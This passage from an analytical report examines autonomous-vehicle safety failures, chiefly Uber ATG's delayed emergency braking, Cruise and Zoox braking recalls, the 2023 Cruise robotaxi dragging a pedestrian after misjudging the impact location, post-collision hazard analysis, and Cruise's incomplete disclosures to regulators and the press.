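The timing is suggestive, but the employees gave a safety reason in the email: emergency manoeuvres were risky on real roads if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. The press account describes a complete ban on hard braking, whereas the NTSB found a delay and a set of limits. The design may have changed between November and March, or the employees may have simplified their description of it.

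Both motives may have contributed to the decision, since the same setting reduces both rear-end crashes and passenger discomfort. An outsider therefore can't easily judge such a decision from the software alone. A developer who has weighed the risks should be able to produce an analysis dated before the decision. ATG told the NTSB that it had been worried about false alarms, but neither of the NTSB's reports on the software gives a false-alarm rate.

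### The opposite failure at Cruise and Zoox

Federal investigations of two other developers later showed that ATG had reason to fear needless braking. In December 2022 NHTSA began investigating Cruise after three reports of a Cruise car braking hard and being hit from behind. All three cars had a safety operator aboard, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), so having a human in the driver's seat did not prevent these crashes.

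The investigators collected 7,632 hard-braking events. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), these were all the events above certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. The total therefore doesn't measure false alarms. The investigators also concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, 4 of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist.

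Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its vehicles in August 2024. It attributed the unexpected braking to wrong predictions about vehicles or cyclists coming up behind, to sensors that became less precise when those road users were very close, and to mistaken reactions to something ahead. But Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, arguing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. It said it had filed the recall at NHTSA's request to end the investigation. Both sides could be right, since a fleet may brake needlessly less often than people do and still have a fault that injures cyclists and that a software update can fix.

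Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, had two similar crashes within five days in April 2024. In Las Vegas, a test car braked too hard for a cyclist alongside it just as a motorcyclist behind was accelerating to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly from behind, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. Each motorcyclist hit the car and was injured, Claims Journal (2025) reported. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists four collisions in all. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injury.

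Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, months after updating their software. Zoox (2025) had told NHTSA that neither issue was a defect, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was slight. The harm to a motorcyclist could be more serious. The San Francisco crash also shows that braking can be the wrong response to a real road user, since slowing down does not help a car avoid someone approaching from behind.

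Several recalls since then have concerned hazards that the software recognised late or not at all. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) describes a second Zoox recall, of 270 vehicles, for wrong predictions about cars that approached slowly from the side and then stopped. In June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, and only then braked hard and tried to steer away, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026). Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of cars after some had passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). A developer that tunes its software to avoid needless braking has to check that the tuning does not cause more failures of this sort.

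### What an argument for a threshold must show

A braking threshold trades one group's risk against another's, and a safety argument has to put numbers on both sides. Suppose that braking in a real emergency prevents an amount of harm B, and that a needless stop causes an average harm C. Braking at once is better than ignoring the alarm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real. In the hypothetical fleet p is 6.4 per cent, so there are about 14.5 false alarms for each real one. Immediate braking is then worthwhile if hitting a pedestrian is more than 14.5 times as bad as an average needless stop.

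The Cruise figures give a very rough idea of C. Four injury crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events is about one in 1,900. At that rate, 14.5 needless stops would have a less than 1 per cent chance of causing an injury crash, which is a small risk compared with the probable death that braking would prevent. The comparison is crude, because some of Cruise's events may have been mild or justified, and a needless stop at 45 mph is more dangerous than one at 20 mph. But only a very large error would reverse the result.

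A much worse false-alarm rate could reverse this result. If the software raised a hundred times as many false alarms, or roughly one every seven miles, the needless stops would cause about three injury crashes for every four real emergencies. ATG's case for the delay may have depended on its software being nearly that bad. But software that unreliable is hardly fit for a 45 mph road at night, and a developer who relied on such a figure would be arguing for testing at lower speeds. A car travelling at 25 mph, 1.2 seconds from impact, can brake at 7 metres per second squared and stop with more than 4 metres to spare.

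In the safety argument, the developer must also compare the chosen design with the alternatives, and ATG had several. The ADS could have braked gently while it checked the alarm. Slowing at 3 metres per second squared during the hold, and at 7 afterwards, would have reduced the impact speed from 40 to about 31 mph, with much less risk to anyone behind. The ADS could also have used its rear-facing sensors to brake harder when nobody was following, or alerted the operator at the start of the one-second hold. For each option, the developer needs to know how many false alarms the delay removes and how much it raises impact speed in real emergencies, and can measure both by replaying recorded drives. The evidence has to come from the speeds and traffic of the stated ODD, since a threshold that is right for a quiet 25 mph loop may be wrong for Mill Avenue.

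### Did the human backup justify the delay?

ATG's main answer was the safety operator, whom it called the primary countermeasure in an emergency. This answer is partly convincing, because every prototype makes dangerous mistakes and a person watching the road can see a pedestrian long before immature software recognizes her. Brad Templeton argues in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* that the safety operator and ATG's protocol for operators were primarily at fault in Tempe, and that the software's failings were secondary. An attentive operator would have had her foot on the brake well before the ADS detected an emergency, so the delay would not have mattered.

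But this defence depends on the operator paying attention. The delay is harmless if she is attentive, because she has already acted, but an inattentive operator doesn't know she has an extra second. The delay therefore did harm only when the safeguard meant to justify it had already failed. A safety case that counted the operator and the automatic brakes as two layers of protection would have been wrong, because ATG had made the brakes wait for the operator.

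A warning at the start of the hold would not have made the design safe. The operator in Tempe looked up about 1 second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it, so she took about 1.7 seconds to react. With the same reaction time, a warning 1.2 seconds before impact would have led her to brake about half a second after impact. She might have steered sooner, but one second is too short to hand an emergency to someone who is looking elsewhere.

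The engineers' email, as Business Insider described it, has the same flaw. The engineers start from the possibility that the operator does not take over in time, and conclude that the car should leave emergencies to the operator. They were worried about inattentive drivers in other cars, but they also needed an estimate of how often their own operators looked away, which ATG could have produced with its cameras. If operators typically looked down as much as Vasquez did on her last drive, about a third of the time, then in three or four of the hypothetical fleet's ten emergencies, nobody would be watching the road while the car held back its brakes.

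## Why did the Cruise robotaxi drag a pedestrian?

The Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian because its software calculated that she was beside the car when she was underneath it. The software therefore treated the collision as a side impact. Its rule for side impacts was to pull over out of traffic, so the car kept driving. The initial collision had different causes.

Most of the detail comes from Exponent's technical report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission as an appendix to the Quinn Emanuel review. Exponent worked for Cruise, used data that Cruise supplied, and did not have time to examine every relevant part of the software. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the public version of its report redacts even the number of cameras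 on the car. SFMTA's *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) dispute that either commissioned report is accurate or complete, though their specific objections concern Cruise's good faith and the fire department's statements, not the car's movements. Nobody has seriously disputed the times and speeds, which come from the car's own logs and video, but Exponent's judgements about what was avoidable need more caution.

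### From the green light to the final stop

At 9:29 pm the robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with no passengers, was waiting at a red light at Market Street, in the right-hand of two lanes. A human-driven Nissan Sentra was waiting on its left. About two seconds after the light turned green, a woman stepped off the right-hand kerb into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then paused in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

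The times below count from when the robotaxi's bumper touched the pedestrian. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) read the first two speeds off Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk | A pedestrian, soon predicted to cross the car's lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | A pedestrian |
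| −4.7 | 15.0 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | A pedestrian and a car, neither predicted to enter the robotaxi's path |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She comes off the Nissan | A pedestrian, intermittently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands face down in the robotaxi's lane | A pedestrian, intermittently |
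| −0.25 | 19.1 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | Occupied space ahead |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her | A side impact |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 | 0 | First stop | An unacceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | Rises to 7.7 | The car pulls forward with her underneath | Her legs, briefly, without a label |
| 5.8 | – | The wheels have been turning at different rates | A fault in the car |
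| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop, about 20 feet further on | – |

The Nissan's driver fled. Police found that driver most at fault but also cited the pedestrian. By 9:40 pm, firefighters were using heavy rescue tools to free her, according to the timeline in Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report.

### How the software lost track of her

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Cruise had recalibrated the car's right front camera that morning, and tests afterwards showed no remaining problem.

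Unlike Uber ATG's car in Tempe, the Cruise car recognised the pedestrian. Its lidar detected her 38 seconds before impact, while she was still on the pavement, and the software labelled and tracked her correctly until the Nissan hit her. The weakness was in the planner, which compared predicted paths only with the car's own and did not check whether two other road users might hit each other. From 4.8 seconds before impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but neither led into the robotaxi's lane, so the planner did not brake. The car moved slightly to the right within its lane, possibly because of the woman, and continued to speed up.

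The robotaxi's tracking of the pedestrian began to fail within a second of the first collision. She was on the Nissan for about 1.7 seconds, first on the bonnet and then tumbling to the roof, before she fell into the robotaxi's lane. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's analysis of this stage, so the exact reason for the failure is unclear. The failure is unsurprising, because a person rolling over a car roof looks and moves very differently from someone walking. But a design that can lose track of a person who has just been hit a few feet away is harder to excuse, and Koopman criticises it for that.

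The software last identified the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. The car still braked because the software detected that something occupied the space ahead and treated the unidentified object as a possible person. This was a sensible precaution, but the first brake command came about half a second after she landed in the lane, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

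### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time only if it had begun braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. At that moment the pedestrian had just landed in the lane, and the car was 21.5 feet from the point of impact. The 0.78 seconds includes the delay in the brakes but no time to detect her, so a car that reacted only once she was in its lane would almost certainly have hit her. Braking sooner could have made the impact less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

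Exponent compared the robotaxi with a human driver using published reaction times of 2.0 to 3.0 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected one. Stopping the car takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver who reacted only when the pedestrian landed would have hit her before braking, so on this narrow test the robotaxi did better than a person. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had 2.9 seconds but needed 3.1 to 4.2 seconds to stop. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well, and might not have noticed the first collision because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

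That conclusion is probably right for most drivers, but the margin is smaller than it looks because braking also delays the car's arrival. Exponent calculated that a driver could start braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact and still stop. Someone who reacted to the Nissan's collision in 2.0 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before impact, just early enough to stop. Many drivers who reacted more slowly would still have hit her, but at a lower speed.

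The same figure is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the robotaxi's impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted to the first collision. That collision happened 2.1 seconds before the last useful moment to brake. If the robotaxi had responded to it as quickly as it later responded to the woman in its lane, it would have stopped more than 10 metres short of her. The Nissan's brake lights would have been a poorer cue. According to Exponent's summary, they came on just after the Nissan hit her, but its video analysis puts them only 1.07 seconds before the second impact.

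Koopman mainly criticizes how the robotaxi drove in the seconds before either collision. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car more than doubled its speed because its learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this a potential violation of California's vehicle code, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Cruise could cite the phrase about other action in its defense, but the car then kept accelerating toward the woman when she was stranded in the next lane.

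A rough calculation suggests that the robotaxi could have stopped before reaching her if it had held its speed at 13.5 mph once she left its lane. Going by the recorded speeds, it would have been about 13 metres from her when she landed, instead of 6.5. With the same half-second response, it would have needed about 7 metres to stop.

A pedestrian standing between lanes of moving traffic is reason enough for a driver to slow down, even though few people would have predicted, without hindsight, that the Nissan would throw her sideways. Koopman points out that she might have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the robotaxi's path. Exponent's reaction times start no earlier than the Nissan's collision, so they leave out any slowing a careful driver might have done before then. Koopman also objects that Exponent's standard of comparison keeps shifting, from a highly capable machine that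 can safely accelerate toward a pedestrian to an ordinary human who could not have reacted in time.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed the car to respond to a collision according to its estimated severity, which depended partly on what the car had hit and where. The software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, including objects it couldn't identify. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent "pedestrian" label didn't affect what the car did after the impact.

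The pedestrian's position affected where the software located the impact. It used its tracks of nearby objects from just before contact. By then she was so close that the lidars feeding this system detected only one raised leg, bent up and out toward the next lane. The software had no consistent track of her true position and placed her at the side of the car, although the front bumper had hit her.

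A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software classed a side impact as less severe, which triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Pulling over might be reasonable after two cars scrape doors in the middle of a junction, but it is dangerous whenever the software could be wrong about where a person is.

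The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, with a bike lane on its right, so it met the location requirement for this kind of stop. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the spot. Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. The car would apparently have stayed where it was if either error had been absent. Cruise later told NHTSA that its updated software would have kept the car still.

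Nobody outside the car had a chance to intervene. The car requested remote assistance, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), but stood still for only about 0.05 seconds. Staff at the assistance centre in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. In notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator recalled seeing the woman flung onto the robotaxi's bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another said that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. The first account also does not fit easily with Exponent's finding that the woman was face down on the road before the robotaxi reached her, though Koopman accepts that she was at least partly on the bonnet.

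### What the cameras showed and why the car stopped

The wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the moment of impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but neither classified nor tracked them, so the images had no effect on what the car did.

The car stopped because its wheels were behaving abnormally. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement, and 3.8 seconds after the impact the car recorded a traction-control event, which occurs when a wheel loses grip. The left rear wheel's rotation also began to differ from that of the others. Two seconds later, the difference had grown large enough to put the ADS into a "degraded state", a mode meant for malfunctions, and the car began its final stop. According to Luu's notes, the system had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor.

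The car stopped dragging the pedestrian without detecting that anyone was underneath. Cruise had programmed it to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over, about five times as far as it went. The final stop took three seconds, although Exponent describes it as immediate. Koopman notes that this mode calls for a gradual slowdown. Hard braking from 7.7 mph would have stopped the car in about half a second.

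### The human comparison after the impact

Exponent found that an alert and attentive human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without finding out more. This finding against Cruise deserves more weight than those in its favour, because Cruise paid for the analysis. It also doesn't depend on an estimate of reaction times, because the right response was to stay stopped.

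Koopman explains in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that a human driver would have done better because they would have remembered seeing the woman go under the car a moment earlier. Even a driver who had started to move would have felt something large under the wheels and stopped sooner. The robotaxi had recorded similar information in its object tracks, camera images and wheel sensors, but its software did not combine it. This comparison is with a good driver, though. The Nissan's driver also stopped after hitting her, but then left.

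It is unclear how much of her injury the dragging caused. In its suspension order, the California DMV said only that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, while Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries much worse. A contractor Cruise sent to the scene found blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi finally stopped.

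## Why was movement after a collision not treated as a hazard?

Cruise had planned what its cars should do after a collision, and it treated pulling over as a safety measure. In its recall report, Cruise said the manoeuvre was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a crash. Engineers who see a manoeuvre as a safety measure have less reason to ask whom it could hurt. The published documents do not clearly show whether anyone at Cruise asked that before October 2023.

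### Where hazard analysis tends to stop

A collision is the obvious event to build a car's hazard analysis around. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) works through a typical case, in which an automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazard is injury to a vulnerable road user, the dangerous behaviour is driving too fast to slow down in time, and the hazardous event is the car hitting the pedestrian. An analysis like this leads to measures that act before the impact, such as driving more slowly past parked cars.

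If analysts stop at the collision, they miss the next few seconds, when the car can still move and the person may be lying against it. They may also underrate the danger of slow collisions. A bump at 5 mph rarely causes serious injury by itself, but it can knock someone under the car.

The main safety standards have a similar limit. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 with functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken. Kröger and Brettin (2026) report in *Automated vehicles* that both standards cover driving only until the vehicle comes to a standstill. They found no detailed specification for what happens next in those standards or in EU, German, Swiss or US federal rules.

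To cover the period after a collision, engineers can start their analysis at the moment of impact. They assume that the car has stopped and that someone may be beside it, against it or underneath it, then ask what each possible movement would do to that person. A pullover then looks much more dangerous. In ordinary driving, the planner protects people by locating them and steering around them, but someone touching the car is in the area its sensors cover worst and may already be in front of a wheel.

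### What Cruise had planned

Cruise had documents that explained the purpose of the pullover and justified the criteria for where a car could stop. Exponent reviewed them, but their contents are redacted in the public version of its report.

Cruise used a five-level scale for malfunctions, and Exponent reproduced it from the company's 2022 safety report. At level 3 the car pulls over, at level 4 it slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, and at level 5 it stops quickly in its lane. The levels rank how well the car can still drive. None of the descriptions mentions a person near the car, although a response on this scale eventually stopped the robotaxi.

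The morning after the crash, Cruise staff prepared for a meeting with NHTSA. According to notes in the Quinn Emanuel report, the company's director of systems integrity proposed to explain that remote assistance had classed the crash as a "minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover". The remark suggests that some staff thought the car was designed to keep driving after a minor collision. Remote assistance's classification cannot be why the car moved, however, because it had set off before anyone connected to it.

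In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), NHTSA asked Cruise whether, before October, its software requirements had covered behaviour after a crash with a vulnerable road user. It also asked whether Cruise had tested how the car would respond to a person beneath it. NHTSA's closing summary, published in January 2025, does not report the answers.

The recall report gives only indirect evidence. Its chronology starts on the day of the crash. Cruise spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations, and began to assess the safety risk on 23 October. Three days later it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise may have done an earlier assessment that missed this case, or it may not have done one.

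Road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. At the estimated rates, the chance of driving that far without such an event is between 61 per cent (e^−0.5) and 95 per cent (e^−0.05). A hazard analysis could have found the problem much earlier.

Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and it was rare per mile. But a developer should also ask how often the car responds wrongly after hitting someone. Cruise identified five collisions between its cars and pedestrians for NHTSA, presumably including this one. With one dragging in five collisions, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent, so the sample is too small to justify calling the problem negligible.

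### Which of Koopman's lessons follow from Exponent's findings?

Safety engineering recommendations were outside the scope of both the Exponent and Quinn Emanuel reports. The lessons in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* are therefore Koopman's own, and Exponent's findings support some of them better than others.

The best-supported claim is that a car needs robust sensing during and after a collision before it can safely automate its response. This follows almost directly from Exponent's finding that the software got the location of the impact wrong.

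Koopman also argues that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, should be unambiguous before the car moves. This is sound, but the rule must also catch cases where the software is confident but wrong. In San Francisco, the software had placed the woman at the side of the car, and a rule that made the car wait only when the software was uncertain might have let it drive on. The rule could, for example, require two independent sources to agree. In this crash the sources conflicted, because the car had braked for something directly ahead a quarter of a second before it registered a side impact.

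Koopman calls the pullover rule a poor approach to safety because Cruise's software treated an unidentified object as possibly a person, yet the car could hit such an object and then move on its own. Exponent's account of the software supports that judgement, because even a correctly identified side impact leaves a person lying next to the wheels.

Another lesson is that developers should not let their sense of which scenarios are reasonable override methodical safety engineering. The evidence is Quinn Emanuel's record of Cruise staff using phrases such as "insane hypothetical". Staff made these remarks after the crash, so they are weak evidence of how engineers had worked before it. The remarks also concerned the difficulty of tracking a person thrown from another car. An analyst could see the danger of pulling over without imagining that sequence, because a cyclist who falls at a junction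 can also end up under the vehicle.

Koopman concludes that Cruise probably removed its safety operators too early. Exponent's finding that an alert driver would not have kept driving supports part of this, since a safety operator would probably have prevented the dragging. Koopman also suggests that Cruise removed the operators for business and publicity reasons, but this is an inference.

### When should the car move?

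The right response depends on whether the car has detected contact, whether it has located the people nearby, and whether staying put is dangerous. In the table below, "clear" means that at least two independent sources indicate that everyone nearby is away from the car and its path, so a person known to be underneath counts as "no". Staying put might be dangerous in a fast lane in fog, for instance, or in rising floodwater.

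| Contact detected? | Everyone clear? | Dangerous to stay? | What the car should do | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Stay stopped, switch on the hazard lights and call for help | Simulations and track tests in which the car never sets off by itself |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Move slowly away from people, with a remote assistant's approval if there is time | Tests with dummies on every side, showing how often the car wrongly reports them clear |
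| Yes | No | No | Stay stopped until someone at the scene has looked | Tests with dummies under and against the car, including with the data link cut |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stay stopped and warn traffic while a remote assistant checks; move only if staying is clearly worse | Estimates of both risks for each type of road; proof that cameras cover the area beside and beneath the car |
| No | Yes | No | Drive on | The rate at which the car misses light contacts |
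| No | Yes | Yes | Leave as in ordinary driving | The same rate in smoke, fog and standing water |
| No | No | No | Stop and treat a person who has vanished nearby as a possible contact | Replays in which the car loses track of someone at close range |
| No | No | Yes | Pause, check again with every sensor and a remote assistant, then creep away if nothing is found | Tests of how far the car moves before it detects resistance at its wheels |

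On 2 October the robotaxi had detected contact, and staying put was not especially dangerous. It was in the outermost lane of a street with a 25 mph limit, with the Nissan stopped beside it. In the table, those two answers lead to "stay stopped" whether or not the woman's position is known, so the location error would not have mattered. Cruise could have based its rule on how dangerous the street was, but the rule depended on which side of the car had been hit, which was hard to determine at that moment.

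The fourth row is the hardest. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a person is under the car. Suppose also that moving would seriously injure that person, and that another vehicle hitting the stopped car would do equal harm. Waiting one minute for a remote assistant is then worse than moving only if traffic would hit the stopped car more than once every 20 minutes on average. Emergency crews reached the San Francisco scene after eight minutes, and waiting that long is worse only if traffic would hit the car more than about once every 160 minutes (8 / 0.05). A city street is very unlikely to be that dangerous, though an unlit motorway lane could be. The 5 per cent is invented, and a developer would have to replace it with a measured figure.

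### What could remote assistance have added?

If the car had stayed at its first stop, it would have waited about three seconds for remote staff to connect, and then however long they needed to understand what they saw. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

That is likely, but it depends on the remote staff making the right decision. The car first sent them a three-second clip showing only the collision, then a 14-second video about three minutes after the crash. Neither showed the dragging. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team had seen. One operator recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet, yet Cruise's incident team rated the crash as minor 20 minutes later, partly because of how remote assistance had described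 it. Koopman says that nothing in the reports explains this rating.

Remote staff may also have to judge a crash after a long quiet period, with incomplete data and several vehicles to watch. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely in these conditions, although experience may reduce them. Their article concerns privately owned cars, but the same difficulties apply to a robotaxi centre. The car should therefore stay stopped until a remote assistant has checked specific camera views and approved movement. Silence or a lost connection should not count as approval.

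Koopman adds that remote staff should alert the emergency services as soon as they suspect an injury. The reports contain no evidence that Cruise or its contractors did so on 2 October. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. When emergency crews arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote team to keep the car still.

### The recall of 950 vehicles

Cruise submitted its recall report on 2 November 2023, and NHTSA (2023) lists it under 7 November. The recall covered the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems, all of which Cruise considered defective. The affected software dated back to 26 October 2021, so vehicles with the fault may have been on the road for two years.

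In Cruise's narrow description of the defect, the car could try to pull over when it should remain still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise sent a software update to its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning those cars to service. The recall report does not explain how the new software would have kept the car still on 2 October.

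The missing detail affects how much protection the update gave. If Cruise improved only the estimate of where an impact had occurred, the car could still drive off after misjudging a person's position in some other way. If Cruise made the car stay still after any collision with a possible person, the update would also protect against unforeseen errors. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operating.

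A similar problem appeared at Zoox 19 months after the Cruise crash. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit an empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but stopped without touching the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox (2025) told NHTSA that it had paused all driverless operations, then found the cause, updated the software and tested the change within a week. According to Carrier Management, the update improved the tracking of nearby pedestrians and kept the vehicle from moving when someone was close. Preventing movement near a person is a broader safeguard than correcting one mistaken impact location, but it still depends on detecting the person.

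### The case against always stopping

A stopped car can be dangerous. When NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise in December 2022, it warned that immobilised cars could put passengers at risk as they got out, and that other drivers might swerve into oncoming traffic or a bike lane to get past (NHTSA, 2022). Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM's Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues* reported the agency was also concerned that stranded cars could block emergency vehicles and delay their response.

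These concerns help explain why a developer would want its cars out of the way. Stranded robotaxis drew intense public criticism in the summer of 2023. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the pullover design, though this is speculation about motive.

In August 2024, NHTSA concluded its investigation, finding that the risk from a stopped car depended heavily on where it had stopped and how visible it was, and that automatic hazard lights helped. None of the incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or injury. This is fairly reassuring about collisions with stopped cars, but it is weaker evidence about delays to emergency vehicles, because a count of crashes would not include a patient who waited longer for an ambulance.

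The objection is strongest for cars that stop because their software cannot handle a situation, which can happen often and to many cars at once. It is weaker after a collision with a person, because such collisions are rare. If each of the five that Cruise identified had blocked a lane for an hour, the total would have been five hours over the whole period. Emergency crews also need to reach the place where the car stopped, and moving it could make their work harder.

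Cars would stop more often if they also had to stay put after hitting a traffic cone, or after driving over a pothole that the software mistook for a collision. A developer therefore needs to measure how often its collision detector raises false alarms and how quickly remote staff can clear them. A two-minute stop after a false alarm is a nuisance, but a car that waits an hour for a technician could block a fire engine.

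### What the rules now require after a crash

European rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after the vehicle's self-checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires a human to be involved before the vehicle resumes driving. In Germany, a remote supervisor must check the vehicle's proposed manoeuvre before the vehicle returns to traffic.

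These rules might not have stopped the Cruise car, because they govern a vehicle leaving a minimal risk condition. The robotaxi was still trying to reach that condition after its software had rejected the first stopping place. A rule would clearly have applied if it prohibited movement after a possible collision with a person until someone had confirmed that moving was safe.

California's rule on "exacerbating injury" plainly covers dragging someone the car has already hit, but the developer still has to work out which movements could do that. NHTSA's 2023 questions to Cruise are a useful starting list, although they are not requirements for other companies. NHTSA asked whether the software could recognise a pedestrian who had fallen, predict what happens to objects too close for its sensors to pick up, and link a detected collision to the person the car hit. It also asked whether remote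 staff could see well enough to make that link themselves.

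## What did Cruise tell regulators and the public?

Cruise contacted regulators within hours of the crash, but it did not volunteer that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Its staff planned to play a video that showed the dragging and then answer questions. In most of the meetings, the video failed or the officials missed the end of it, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

Most of the chronology comes from the Quinn Emanuel review, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that licenses robotaxi passenger services. The review quotes internal messages and gives the times staff sent them, so it is strong evidence of who knew what and when.

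### Who knew about the dragging

A contractor who photographed the scene had some understanding that night that the car had dragged the woman. His pictures were in an incident database by 2:23 am on 3 October, and more than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 am onward. Quinn Emanuel could not tell who had looked at the pictures, and it found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging on the night of 2 October.

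Managers were worried that early news reports mentioned only the robotaxi and not the Nissan, whose role was clear from the 14-second video the robotaxi had sent. At 12:16 am, communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", not yet knowing that this was wrong.

The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system alerted nobody until 6:28 am, when the rest of the car's data had uploaded. At 3:45 am Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted in a chat channel with 77 members that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath, which he had worked out from remote assistance data. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 am where this was discussed, and during the meeting the chief operating officer messaged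 six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt.

Senior leaders met at 6:45 am and considered correcting the company's public statement. They decided against it, according to one interviewee, because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. Communications staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October about the dragging, Cruise chose not to respond. Forbes published the story the next day. Cruise dropped the false line only on 13 October, after one of its lawyers objected.

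Smith calls this the undeniably egregious part of the affair and argues that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally. The messages support him, since they show that after the early meetings, senior communications staff knew that the car had moved, but the company kept denying it.

### The plan to let the video speak for itself

Cruise treated officials differently from reporters, at least in intention. It meant to show them the full video and wait for questions.

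| Audience | First briefing | What Cruise said or showed | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's Office | 3 October, 9:05 or 10:05 am (the review gives both) | Played the full video over a poor connection; did not mention the dragging | Shown on the call, perhaps not clearly |
| NHTSA | 3 October, 10:30 am | Video failed before the dragging; staff did not mention it | Sent 3 October, 1:40 pm |
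| DMV and California Highway Patrol | 3 October, 11:30 am | Video disputed; staff did not mention the dragging | Sent 13 October |
| CPUC | 3 October, about 12:30 pm, by phone | Did not mention the dragging | Sent 19 October |
| City transport agency, police and fire departments | 3 October, 3:30 pm | Played the full video without faults; confirmed the movement when asked | Shown at the meeting |
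| Press | Night of 2–3 October | Said that the car stopped at once; showed a clip that ended around the robotaxi's impact | Never shown |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel described the car's movement as the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case NHTSA raised it, although the agency had already done so in an email that morning. The email asked Cruise to cover how the car moved "following impact" and whether the system or remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. Quinn Emanuel quotes the email but still describes the disclosure failure in terms of questions NHTSA did not ask.

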